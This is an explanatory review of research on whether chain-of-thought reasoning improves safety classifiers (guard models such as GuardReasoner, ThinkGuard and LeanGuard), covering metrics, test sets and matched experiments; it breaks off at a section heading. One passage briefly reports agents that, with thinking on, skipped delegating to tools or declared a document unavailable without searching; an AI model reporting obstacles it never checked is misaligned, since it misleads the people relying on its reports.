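# When Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Fails to Improve or Degrades Safety Classification

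## What do safety classifiers decide, and how is reasoning added to them?

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a prompt or a chatbot's reply and labels it harmful or harmless, or identifies which rule the text breaks. Companies run it alongside a chatbot to check prompts, replies, or both, and they block or review whatever it flags. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

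Early guard models mostly worked in direct mode, giving a verdict with no written reasoning. Since early 2025, many have worked in reasoning mode, where the classifier writes a chain-of-thought (text in which a model works through a question) before giving its verdict. The extra text takes time and computing power for every item, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that it may not improve accuracy. Reasoning sometimes makes the verdict worse. A single overall score can hide which of these has happened, so it is important to specify what classifiers decide and how researchers count their mistakes.

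### Two prompts and a reply

*THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a public test set in which a user asks how to commit a crime without leaving evidence. This is explicit harm, which a reader can recognise without context or decoding.

Another user asks, "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" A keyword filter would flag the word "kill", but the user only wants to stop a program, so the right label is harmless. Flagging this question would be a false alarm, while letting the crime question through would be a miss.

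Replies need to be judged separately from prompts. In another exchange that Wen and colleagues print, a user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the chatbot suggests using emergency exits or dashing through the turnstile. The reply is harmful because it helps the user do this. If the chatbot had refused, its reply would have been harmless even though the prompt was just as harmful. Many guard models also make a third decision, which is whether the chatbot refused or complied.

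A policy defines what counts as harmful, so the same post can break one site's rules and comply with another's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier does not take the policy as input and has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

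### Counting the mistakes

Take an invented test of 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless items | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5%.
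- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Recall, the share of harmful items caught: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 71.1%.
- False-positive rate, the share of harmless items flagged: 45 / 900 = 5%.

Accuracy overstates the classifier's performance here, since a model that labeled every item harmless would still score 90%. That is one reason most guard-model papers report F1. The false-positive rate can also mislead. It is only 5% here, but more than a third of the flags are wrong because harmless items outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

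A safety classifier usually bases each verdict on a score between 0 and 1, and flags an item if the score is above the decision threshold. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, obtain the score by writing the model's answer up to the point where the verdict belongs, then reading the probabilities the model gives to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. In reasoning mode, they do this after the model has finished reasoning. The default threshold is 0.5.

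Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the classifier miss more harmful items. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of harmful items the classifier still catches when it wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless ones. In the invented test, the threshold would have to rise until the classifier flagged at most 9 of the 900 harmless items. If 50 of the 100 harmful items still scored above it, recall would be 50%. Chegini and colleagues argue that deployed systems often have to work at limits this strict, because a classifier that blocks one legitimate query in ten drives users away.

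### Three ways to add reasoning

The easiest way to add reasoning to a classifier is to request it in the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Chegini and colleagues give a general-purpose model one of two nearly identical prompts. The direct prompt requests a classification, while the reasoning prompt requests a "reasoning" field followed by the classification and includes a one-sentence sample of each kind of reasoning.

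Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples that contain both written reasoning and a verdict. In *GuardReasoner*, the best-known use of this method, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with four public collections of labelled prompts and replies. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each prompt and reply with the correct labels, and had it write reasoning steps that led to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, an average of between three and four per example.

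Training then ran in two stages. The first was reasoning supervised fine-tuning, in which Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce the reasoning and then the verdict. The loss is −log P(R, Y | I, X, S), where R is the reasoning, Y the verdict, I the instruction, X the prompt and S the reply.

The second stage focuses on hard cases. The model from the first stage answers each training item several times with some randomness, and Liu and colleagues keep the items it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Three further models, trained on different parts of the data, supply more such items. For each item, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer, including the reasoning, and apply direct preference optimization, which makes the correct answer more probable relative to the incorrect one. Items with more wrong answers get more weight, though the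 weights only range from 0.8 to 1.2. This stage raised average F1 by less than one point over the first stage at every model size.

ThinkGuard looks similar but gives its verdict before its explanation. Wen and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on human labels and critiques, which are explanations written by larger models that were given the correct label. A language model generates text from left to right, so ThinkGuard's explanation cannot affect the verdict that precedes it. Any benefit from the explanations has to come through training, and the verdict is direct by the definitions above.

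Wen and colleagues also tried the opposite order. With 15,000 training examples, explaining first gave 78.1% accuracy on their main test set, and deciding first gave 81.2%. With 9,000 examples, explaining first again had lower accuracy but a slightly higher F1 than deciding first.

The remaining way to add reasoning is to use a model with a built-in thinking mode and switch it on. Models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 reason by default. To get a direct verdict from them, Chegini and colleagues place an empty pair of thinking tags at the start of the answer, so the model continues as if it had already finished thinking. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025).

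Some developers combine these methods by training one guard model for both modes. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that such dual-mode models can keep their performance while running faster. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic mode, in which the model predicts whether a case is hard enough to need reasoning.

### Why developers expected it to help

Liu and colleagues criticized existing guard models on three grounds: training on labels alone limited their performance, they didn't explain their decisions, and they handled harms outside their fixed categories poorly. Written reasoning might help with each of these problems. Wen and colleagues drew on the distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They argued that a classifier that decides in a single pass confuses sensitive but harmless text with harmful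 text and is fooled by prompts designed to mislead it.

Liu and colleagues' tests supported the hope that reasoning would improve safety classification. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its average F1 from 73.7% to 78.6%, although the older GPT-4 gained only 0.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner reached 84.0%, compared with 67.5% for a model trained on the same four collections without reasoning.

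That last gap likely overstates the benefit of reasoning, because something probably went wrong with the label-only baseline. A label-only model trained on just one of the four collections scored 78.9%, so adding data had made the label-only approach much worse, mainly at detecting refusals. ThinkGuard beat its own label-only version by less, with an average F1 of 74.8% against 72.3%, and the label-only version had the higher F1 on BeaverTails, the source of ThinkGuard's training data.

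### Repairs and breaks

Average scores show whether reasoning helped overall. To see how it affected individual verdicts, researchers can run the classifier on each item with and without reasoning.

| | Reasoning verdict right | Reasoning verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict right | Right in both | Break |
| Direct verdict wrong | Repair | Wrong in both |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues build this comparison into AdaGuard's training. A repair, which they call a "flip", earns the largest reward (+1.5), and a break receives a larger penalty (−1.25) than being wrong in both modes (−0.75).

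Suppose N items include A that both modes get right, R that reasoning repairs and B that reasoning breaks. Direct mode gets A + B items right and reasoning mode gets A + R, so reasoning changes accuracy by (R − B) / N.

Direct mode made 65 mistakes on the 1,000 invented items. If reasoning corrects 40 of those mistakes but reverses 50 of the 935 correct verdicts, the net loss is 10 correct verdicts, and accuracy falls from 93.5% to 92.5%. This happens even though reasoning fixes well over half of the mistakes and reverses only about one in nineteen of the correct verdicts.

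Reasoning has less room to improve accuracy on easy text, where direct mode makes few mistakes and there are more correct verdicts to spoil. If reasoning corrects 62% of direct mode's mistakes, as in this example, it improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 4.3% of the correct verdicts. At the same correction rate, that limit falls to 0.6% if direct mode is 99% accurate and rises to 41% if direct mode is 60% accurate.

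It also matters which verdicts break, because a broken verdict on a harmless item is a new false alarm and one on a harmful item is a new miss. Suppose 30 of the 40 repairs remove false alarms and 10 catch missed harm, while 40 of the 50 breaks fall on harmless items and 10 on harmful ones. Recall stays at 80%, but false alarms rise from 45 to 55 and F1 drops from 71.1% to 68.1%.

Published error counts can mislead if they cover only harmless or only harmful items. Chegini and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B in direct mode wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items. Reasoning cleared 705 of those and wrongly flagged only 63 that direct mode had passed, a net gain of 642. They use this to illustrate how reasoning raises accuracy. But in their results table, the model's accuracy across the safety test sets falls from 80.0% in direct mode to 77.7% with reasoning. If both figures cover the same items,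 the model must have missed over 642 more harmful items with reasoning than in direct mode.

### The test sets

Most studies of reasoning in guard models use the same public datasets. The sizes below come from Liu and colleagues' version of the tests. An "adversarial" prompt is one written to evade a safeguard.

| Test set | What it holds |
|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 user prompts to an open-source chatbot, some adversarial |
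| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 texts that OpenAI released with a 2022 paper on moderation |
| Aegis | 359 prompts from Nvidia's safety collection; some studies use its successor, Aegis 2.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 prompts and 1,768 replies, ordinary and adversarial |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 replies with human labels for one or more kinds of harm |
| SafeRLHF | 2,000 replies from research on training chatbots with human feedback about safety |
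| HarmBench | 239 harmful requests, and 602 replies that include responses to adversarial prompts |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 short and plainly harmful prompts |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests, originally for testing whether chatbots refuse them |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that sound alarming, with harmful ones for contrast; the reply version has 446 items |

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench requests contain only harmful requests, so false alarms are impossible on them, and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. A high score on either set shows only that the classifier misses few harmful requests.

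Some of the labels are also disputable. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to recheck the items that GuardReasoner had apparently misclassified, and with the corrected labels the average F1 of its largest version rose from 84.1% to 91.0%. The procedure was very unlikely to lower the score, because the annotators rechecked only the model's apparent mistakes and could see its explanations. Even so, the uncertainty about some of the labels is larger than a gap of one or two points between modes.

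## Where has chain-of-thought hurt classification outside safety?

Disputed labels make small effects of reasoning hard to measure in safety tests. Other classification tasks have answers that anyone can check, such as whether a word reads the same backwards. Researchers compared direct answering with reasoning on such tasks before most guard models used reasoning.

### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

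*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiles 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from the same model on the same dataset. The comparisons come from 110 papers, found in a search of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences.

| Kind of task | Average gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
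| All others together | 0.7 |

The last row includes text classification, where they placed hate speech detection. They don't count the 0.7-point gain from reasoning as a win, because reasoning uses more computation and a fair test would let direct mode use the same amount, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested chain-of-thought reasoning with 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by as much as 66.9 points, but made almost no difference on most tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

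To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation. A model first wrote its plan for a problem as a short program or a set of logical statements. It then either answered immediately, worked through the plan in words, or passed the plan to software to execute. Having a plan usually explained little of the gain. Working through the steps explained more, and using the software produced better results still. Reasoning seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, and deciding whether an ordinary prompt is harmful involves few of them.

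Reasoning did help on some tasks outside mathematics. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps, and reasoning also helped on a test of moral judgement in which each item combines two separate questions. A guard model that must judge the prompt, the reply and the refusal in one answer has a somewhat similar task, so reasoning might help it more than the 0.7-point average suggests. The survey of papers also excluded models fine-tuned to reason, so it is better evidence about prompting a general-purpose model than about GuardReasoner.

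### Learning an artificial grammar

An average effect near zero can hide large losses on particular tasks. To look for such losses, *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words, and adapted them for language models. Chain-of-thought reasoning caused large losses on three of the six.

One of these tasks is to recognise words from an invented language. A finite-state grammar generates the words. It is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and any path from the start to the end spells a word. A very small grammar might have these rules:

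- From point 1, write T and go to point 2, or write V and go to point 3.
- From point 2, write P and stay there, or write X and go to point 3.
- From point 3, write S and stop.

This grammar produces VS, TXS, TPXS, TPPXS and so on. It can't produce TPVS, because no arrow marked V leaves point 2.

The model gets 15 words from the grammar, but not the diagram, and has to say whether a new word belongs. Liu, Geng and colleagues built 100 grammars and tested 44 words on each. Half of the words were genuine and half had one letter replaced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

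| Model | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Seven of the eight models tested both with and without reasoning did significantly worse with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. GPT-4o's score fell by 23 points. This is better evidence about reasoning than the paper's headline drop of 36.3 points, which compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning.

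### Learning labels with exceptions

In another task, the model sorts a list of ten vehicles into two classes. One feature of the vehicles predicts the class 80% of the time, three are irrelevant, and the licence plate identifies each vehicle uniquely. The model guesses each vehicle's class in turn and learns after each guess whether it was right. It repeats the list until it gets all ten right in a single pass or has made 15 passes.

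If the model looks for a general rule, it will classify eight vehicles correctly and get the two exceptions wrong. To get all ten right, it has to match each plate to its earlier label, which it can do because all the previous guesses and feedback stay in the prompt.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when answering directly and 12.5 when reasoning. With reasoning, it often never finished, and its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, which is what the general rule would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. A prompt that told the model to match licence plates removed the loss, so the model could follow the better method while reasoning but didn't find it by default.

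The third loss was in face recognition, where GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The other three tasks showed no consistent loss. Reasoning raised GPT-4o from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of logical contradictions, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 to 14 points on choosing the best of four apartments described by long lists of features. People struggle to remember that many features, but a model has them all in its prompt. Reasoning made no significant difference in estimating water levels in tilted cups.

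Liu, Geng and colleagues chose these six tasks because reasoning was likely to fail on them, so the results don't show how common such failures are. But the losses can be much larger than anything visible in the averages. When the researchers drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, none had as large an average loss as the six tasks.

### Switching thinking on and off

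In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) tested each of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with thinking switched on and off. The models had to read a short German description of a tumour and give its code in the ICD-10 classification of diseases. The first three characters of a code give the broad category, such as C34 for lung cancer, and a further digit gives the exact site.

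In tests by Lenz and colleagues, thinking did not raise the share of exactly correct codes, and often lowered it, though it slightly raised the share with the right category. Thinking took 7.9 to 37 seconds per question, compared with 0.05 to 0.19 seconds for direct answers. They ran thinking on only a tenth of the 2,024 test descriptions and used random sampling only for thinking, so small differences in accuracy could be noise.

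The models had plenty of room to improve, since in direct mode they got only 7% to 17% of the codes exactly right. Fine-tuning on public catalogues of codes raised this to 43% to 49%. This suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of the codes, and reasoning is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

The losses in contract review look larger. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to find and quote clauses that pose particular legal risks, or to answer "no related clause". About 30% of the test's 4,128 pairs of contracts and questions have a relevant clause.

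| Qwen3 model | F1, direct | F1, thinking | Existing clause wrongly reported absent, direct | Same, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.411 | 0.075 | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| 8B | 0.530 | 0.540 | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| 14B | 0.473 | 0.387 | 17.4% | 11.7% |

F1 fell sharply for the smallest model even though it overlooked slightly fewer clauses. This is possible because an answer counts as correct only if it covers the whole passage that the experts marked, so a quotation that leaves out a few words counts as a miss. *ContractEval* also reports F2, which gives more weight to recall than F1 does, and the two scores together imply that the 4B model's recall fell from about 34% to 5%. The model reported no clause in only a fifth of the cases where there was one, so it must usually have quoted something that didn't cover the full passage.

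This makes the F1 drop weak evidence about yes-or-no verdicts. With thinking, models of every size were less likely to miss that a clause existed. But at 8B, the same calculation implies that precision fell from about 74% to 59%, so the model also reported more clauses that weren't there.

Character-level tasks are closer to safety classification because several have yes-or-no answers. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B 800 strings, half of them palindromes, and asked whether each was a palindrome.

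| Worked examples in the prompt | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the published statistics imply that chain-of-thought made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected only two. The model's recognition of palindromes fell from 90.8% to 77.3%, while its accuracy on other strings rose from 99.8% to 100%. A similar shift in a safety classifier would mean many more misses and slightly fewer false alarms.

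With no examples in the prompt, however, thinking helped the same model on the same task. With four examples, thinking also raised the model's accuracy at counting characters from 98% to 100%. Google's Gemma4-31B performed almost identically with and without thinking on the four easiest tasks. Larni and colleagues also report gains from reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, but that comparison is unreliable because the model's "non-thinking" setting didn't stop it from reasoning.

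Other work has tried to identify which kinds of task gain little from chain-of-thought. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) list summarisation, factual questions and basic arithmetic as tasks that often need little or no reasoning, citing Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) among others. They also include GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with Sprague and colleagues' results. In Sin and colleagues' own tests, ten open models that answered GSM8K directly got only 11% to 47% right.

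Sin and colleagues also found that asking models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards beat ordinary direct answering in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and test. As with ThinkGuard, the justification came too late to affect the answer, so the instruction itself can matter. When a study uses different prompts for reasoning and direct answering, some of the difference in results may therefore come from the wording of the prompts rather than the reasoning.

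### Why might deliberation hurt?

Liu, Geng and colleagues explain the grammar result by arguing that some patterns are hard to put into words. A model may learn which letters tend to go together without being able to state the rule, and trying to write the rule out can then lead it to the wrong answer. If the same applies to safety classification, reasoning should reduce accuracy most where the signs of harm are many weak cues, such as tone or coded slang.

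Putting a judgment into words should do little to hurt classification of explicit harm, which is easy to describe. This fits findings in psychology that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it, but describing a spoken statement doesn't make them worse at remembering it. So putting judgments into words can't explain worse performance on plainly harmful text.

The comparison with people also has limits. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) notes that some psychologists doubt that people learn such grammars implicitly. Liu, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that only some studies found that looking for rules made people perform worse.

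Weakening a learned association can also be useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the grammar result to the word associations behind social bias, which reasoning reduced in some cases. Weakening the association between "kill" and harm would help a classifier with the question about the frozen Python process. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking similarly helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading misleads, but hurt on trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the first answer was sometimes right.

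The vehicle task may be a better model of moderation, because policies also have general rules with exceptions. A policy may prohibit most instructions for making a weapon but allow a news report that describes a weapon. A classifier that reasons its way to the general rule would flag the report. But the exceptions in the vehicle task were arbitrary, and the model could identify them only by their licence plates. A moderation policy can state and explain its exceptions, which should make reasoning more useful.

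A simpler explanation is that models already score near the maximum on some tasks, so reasoning has few mistakes left to correct. This predicts little or no gain on explicit harm and more on ambiguous text, and it fits the Gemma result well. But it doesn't explain why reasoning would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. It also doesn't explain the tumour results, where accuracy was low and reasoning still didn't help, or the grammar task, where GPT-4o lost far more accuracy than it could have gained.

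Reasoning may also lead models to stray from plain instructions. *ContractEval* suggests that thinking made models overcomplicate simple extraction tasks. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes clearer cases, in which a model that was supposed to delegate work to tools sometimes did a calculation itself and got it wrong, or decided that a document was unavailable without searching for it, when thinking was on. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about other people's beliefs, models often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them.

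A safety classifier usually has to say whether a text breaks a given rule. If it drifted, it would answer a different question, such as whether the user probably means well or whether the information is easy to find elsewhere. Drift should cause errors in both directions, since a model could imagine an innocent purpose for a harmful request or a dangerous one for a harmless request. Clearer instructions should also help, as they did in the vehicle task. The losses may be smaller than in tasks that require a search or a long quotation, because a one-word verdict leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

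Longer reasoning is more likely to drift. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that each step risks an error and these risks add up, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors to limits on how much earlier text a model can attend to. Under either explanation, briefly checking a prompt against a rule should be less error-prone than discussing it at length.

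## Does reasoning add accuracy when harm is easy to recognise?

Guard models already catch almost every plainly harmful prompt without reasoning, so reasoning can improve accuracy very little on those prompts. On broader test sets that mix easy and difficult text, the effect of reasoning ranges from a loss of about two points of F1 to a gain of about two, based on the comparisons that come closest to isolating it and excluding one very small model.

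Few studies fairly compare guards with and without reasoning. A new reasoning guard usually also differs from older guards in size, training data and base model, so any of these could explain a higher score. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to train the same model twice, once with reasoning and once without, and keep everything else the same.

### Training the same model with and without reasoning

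Na trained two copies of a model on GuardReasoner's training data, using the same settings and one pass through the data for each. Each of the 127,465 examples contains a chain of reasoning and three labels, for the prompt, the reply and refusal. One copy learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, while the other learned to write only the labels.

Na trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 13 test sets. The score below is an equally weighted average over the three decisions.

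| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90% |

The most informative result is for Llama, where the two versions differ by 0.07 points. The standard deviation between training runs was as high as 0.4 points for some models. With that much variation and three runs of each version, the true difference could be up to about 0.9 points in either direction. So the experiment rules out a large benefit from reasoning in this model, but not a small one.

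Na also tested the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, whose training included the second stage on hard cases. It scored 82.05%, 0.63 points more than the label-only Llama. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the reasoning.

These scores make Liu and colleagues' label-only baseline of 67.5% look even more doubtful, because Na's label-only Llama scored 14 points higher with less than a sixth of the parameters.

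T5-base did much worse with reasoning, but the drop may be due more to T5 than to reasoning. During training, a model predicts each word from the correct words before it. In use, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes. This problem, called exposure bias, should matter more for a long explanation than for a short label. Na thinks it explains at least part of the seven-point gap and treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

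Na trained ModernBERT-large on the labels and released it as LeanGuard. ModernBERT-large is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and outputs numbers instead of writing words. LeanGuard beat both versions of Llama with about a third of the parameters. But it has no reasoning version to compare with, and its design and original training differ from Llama's. The result therefore shows only that a small model can do this job without reasoning, as Na claims.

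LeanGuard also needs much less computation, though the saving is probably smaller than the hundredfold that Na estimates. Na multiplies the roughly threefold difference in size by the roughly 100 words or word fragments in the reasoning. This assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole input again for each new word, but software usually stores the earlier calculations and reuses them. The reasoning model still has to write its reasoning one word at a time, so it is still slower.

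Na's other experiments provide less evidence about reasoning. After Na corrupted 30% of the training labels, LeanGuard's score fell by only 2.5 points, to 80.56%. Na presents this as evidence that a heavier reasoning guard isn't the more robust choice. But Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so it's unclear which kind of model is more robust to label errors.

The study has a single author, and the models in its matched pairs are small by current standards. Na also concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3 billion parameters, but the study had no label-only model of that size. The conclusion is based on the published score of the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, 82.50%, which is slightly below LeanGuard's. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

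### A small gain in larger models

*Safety Through Reasoning* reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. Researchers at Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled examples. They trained one version on the labels alone and another to reason before giving a label, using explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after seeing the correct labels. They filtered out explanations that were repetitive or rambling, or that revealed DeepSeek-R1 had seen the labels. They repeated the main experiments with Google's smaller Gemma-3-4B.

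| Average F1 | Llama, labels only | Llama, reasoning | Gemma, labels only | Gemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine safety test sets | 83.2% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 83.0% |
| DynaGuardrail (custom policies) | 87.1% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| CoSA (custom policies) | 81.8% | 88.2% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

Reasoning raised Llama's average F1 across the nine safety test sets by 0.9 points. The whole gain came from two sets that the researchers describe as harder, OpenAI Moderation (up 6.9 points) and the replies in XSTest (up 5.9 points). Reasoning lowered the score on five of the other seven sets, and the average across those seven fell by about 0.7 points.

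The 0.9-point gain is also small enough to be partly luck. The researchers report a standard deviation below 0.5 points, but they measured it by running the same trained model several times, so it leaves out the variation between training runs, which Na measured. When the Nvidia researchers trained on four different random samples of 5,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Gemma's gain of 2.3 points is harder to dismiss, so a small average benefit is more likely than none. Although the two studies draw different conclusions, this doesn't contradict Na's result for Llama, which is consistent with a gain of up to about 0.9 points.

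The custom policies test whether the classifier can set aside what it learned in training and follow the policy it is given. In DynaGuardrail, the classifier must apply rules such as a ban on tax advice. CoSA uses settings where the usual rules don't hold, such as a game that permits slurs or a film company that needs graphic descriptions. Reasoning raised Llama's F1 by 6.4 points on CoSA but made little difference on DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap more with the training data.

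The Gemma results only partly show the same pattern, although *Safety Through Reasoning* says they do, particularly on custom policies. Gemma gained 1.9 points on CoSA but lost 1.4 on DynaGuardrail, so its average across the two barely changed. The evidence that reasoning helps on unfamiliar policies therefore comes largely from one model's results on CoSA, where the reasoning version's score had a standard deviation of two points across repeated runs.

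### Does reasoning reduce the need for training data?

The Nvidia researchers also trained the reasoning version of Llama on small random samples of the data. For each sample size, the score below is an average over four samples.

| Training examples | Average F1 on safety tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.4% |
| 500 | 74.6% |
| 1,000 | 78.0% |
| 2,500 | 82.8% |
| 5,000 | 84.0% |
| Full set | 84.1% |

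With 5,000 examples, about 6% of the data, the model did as well as with the full set. Training on 1,000 examples barely improved it, and training on 500 made it worse than it was before training. The researchers report 82.8% for another model trained on 500 examples, but that model went through them 50 times, compared with five times in the other experiments.

They conclude that reasoning models learn from fewer examples than label-only models. But they never trained a label-only model on the small samples, so they can't rule out that it would also have levelled off at 5,000 examples. Na found that the label-only encoder reached 81.43% with a quarter of GuardReasoner's data, or about 32,000 examples, which was within 1.5 points of its score on all the data. That is still far more than 5,000 examples, and the encoder is a different kind of model. A direct test would train Llama on the same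 5,000 examples with and without the explanations.

Explanations could help when data is scarce, since they give the reason an example is harmful as well as its label. But they take work to produce. The Nvidia researchers had to generate, check and regenerate them with a much larger model, while training a label-only model requires only the labels.

### Turning reasoning off in the same model

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini and colleagues usually compared two ways of running the same model rather than training two models. They mainly studied how much harm a classifier catches when false alarms must be rare, but they also reported accuracy at the default threshold. They tested eight models without safety training and one they had fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. The averages below cover nine sets of prompts and replies and give larger sets more weight.

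| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | +11.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | +1.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.9% | 80.2% | −1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | +3.6 |

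Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves accuracy, and it did for seven of the nine models. But the largest gain went to Llama-3-1B, which was barely better than guessing in direct mode and remained the least accurate model even with reasoning. For the other seven models without safety training, the average gain was about 0.1 points. The three models built to reason gained almost nothing or lost accuracy.

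The same three models gained much more from reasoning on the study's other task, checking whether a document supports an answer. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 81.4% to 85.8%, DeepSeek-R1's from 81.4% to 85.0%, and K2-Think's from 83.1% to 85.7%. Checking an answer can take more steps than judging a prompt, because the model may have to find the relevant passage, compare each claim with it and sometimes do arithmetic. Since the models gained from reasoning on this task, poor reasoning ability alone can't explain their poor results on safety.

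The result for the fine-tuned Llama appears to contradict Na's. Both studies used GuardReasoner's training data, yet reasoning added 3.6 points in one and nothing in the other. This is probably mainly because "without reasoning" means different things in the two studies.

Na's label-only model had learned to give labels directly. Chegini and colleagues describe training only one model, on examples that all included reasoning, and they got direct verdicts from it by making it skip the reasoning. Its 76.9% accuracy without reasoning may therefore be well below what the same model would achieve after training on labels alone.

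The scores before fine-tuning support this explanation. In direct mode, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 80.0% before fine-tuning and about three points lower afterwards. That drop would be surprising if the training had prepared the model to give direct verdicts. In reasoning mode, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 77.7% to 80.6%, which is only 0.6 points higher than the original model's accuracy in direct mode.

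Part of the direct mode's loss also comes from the threshold. After fine-tuning, its scores still ranked harmful text above harmless text slightly better than the reasoning scores did. A threshold of 0.5 was probably a poor place to separate the two kinds of text.

The studies also differ in that Na used a smaller model, measured F1 instead of accuracy, and included refusal detection. Reasoning may help an 8-billion-parameter model more than a 1-billion-parameter one. But the Nvidia researchers compared an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with a properly trained label-only one and found that reasoning improved F1 by 0.9 points, which is much closer to Na's result.

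### Models trained for both modes

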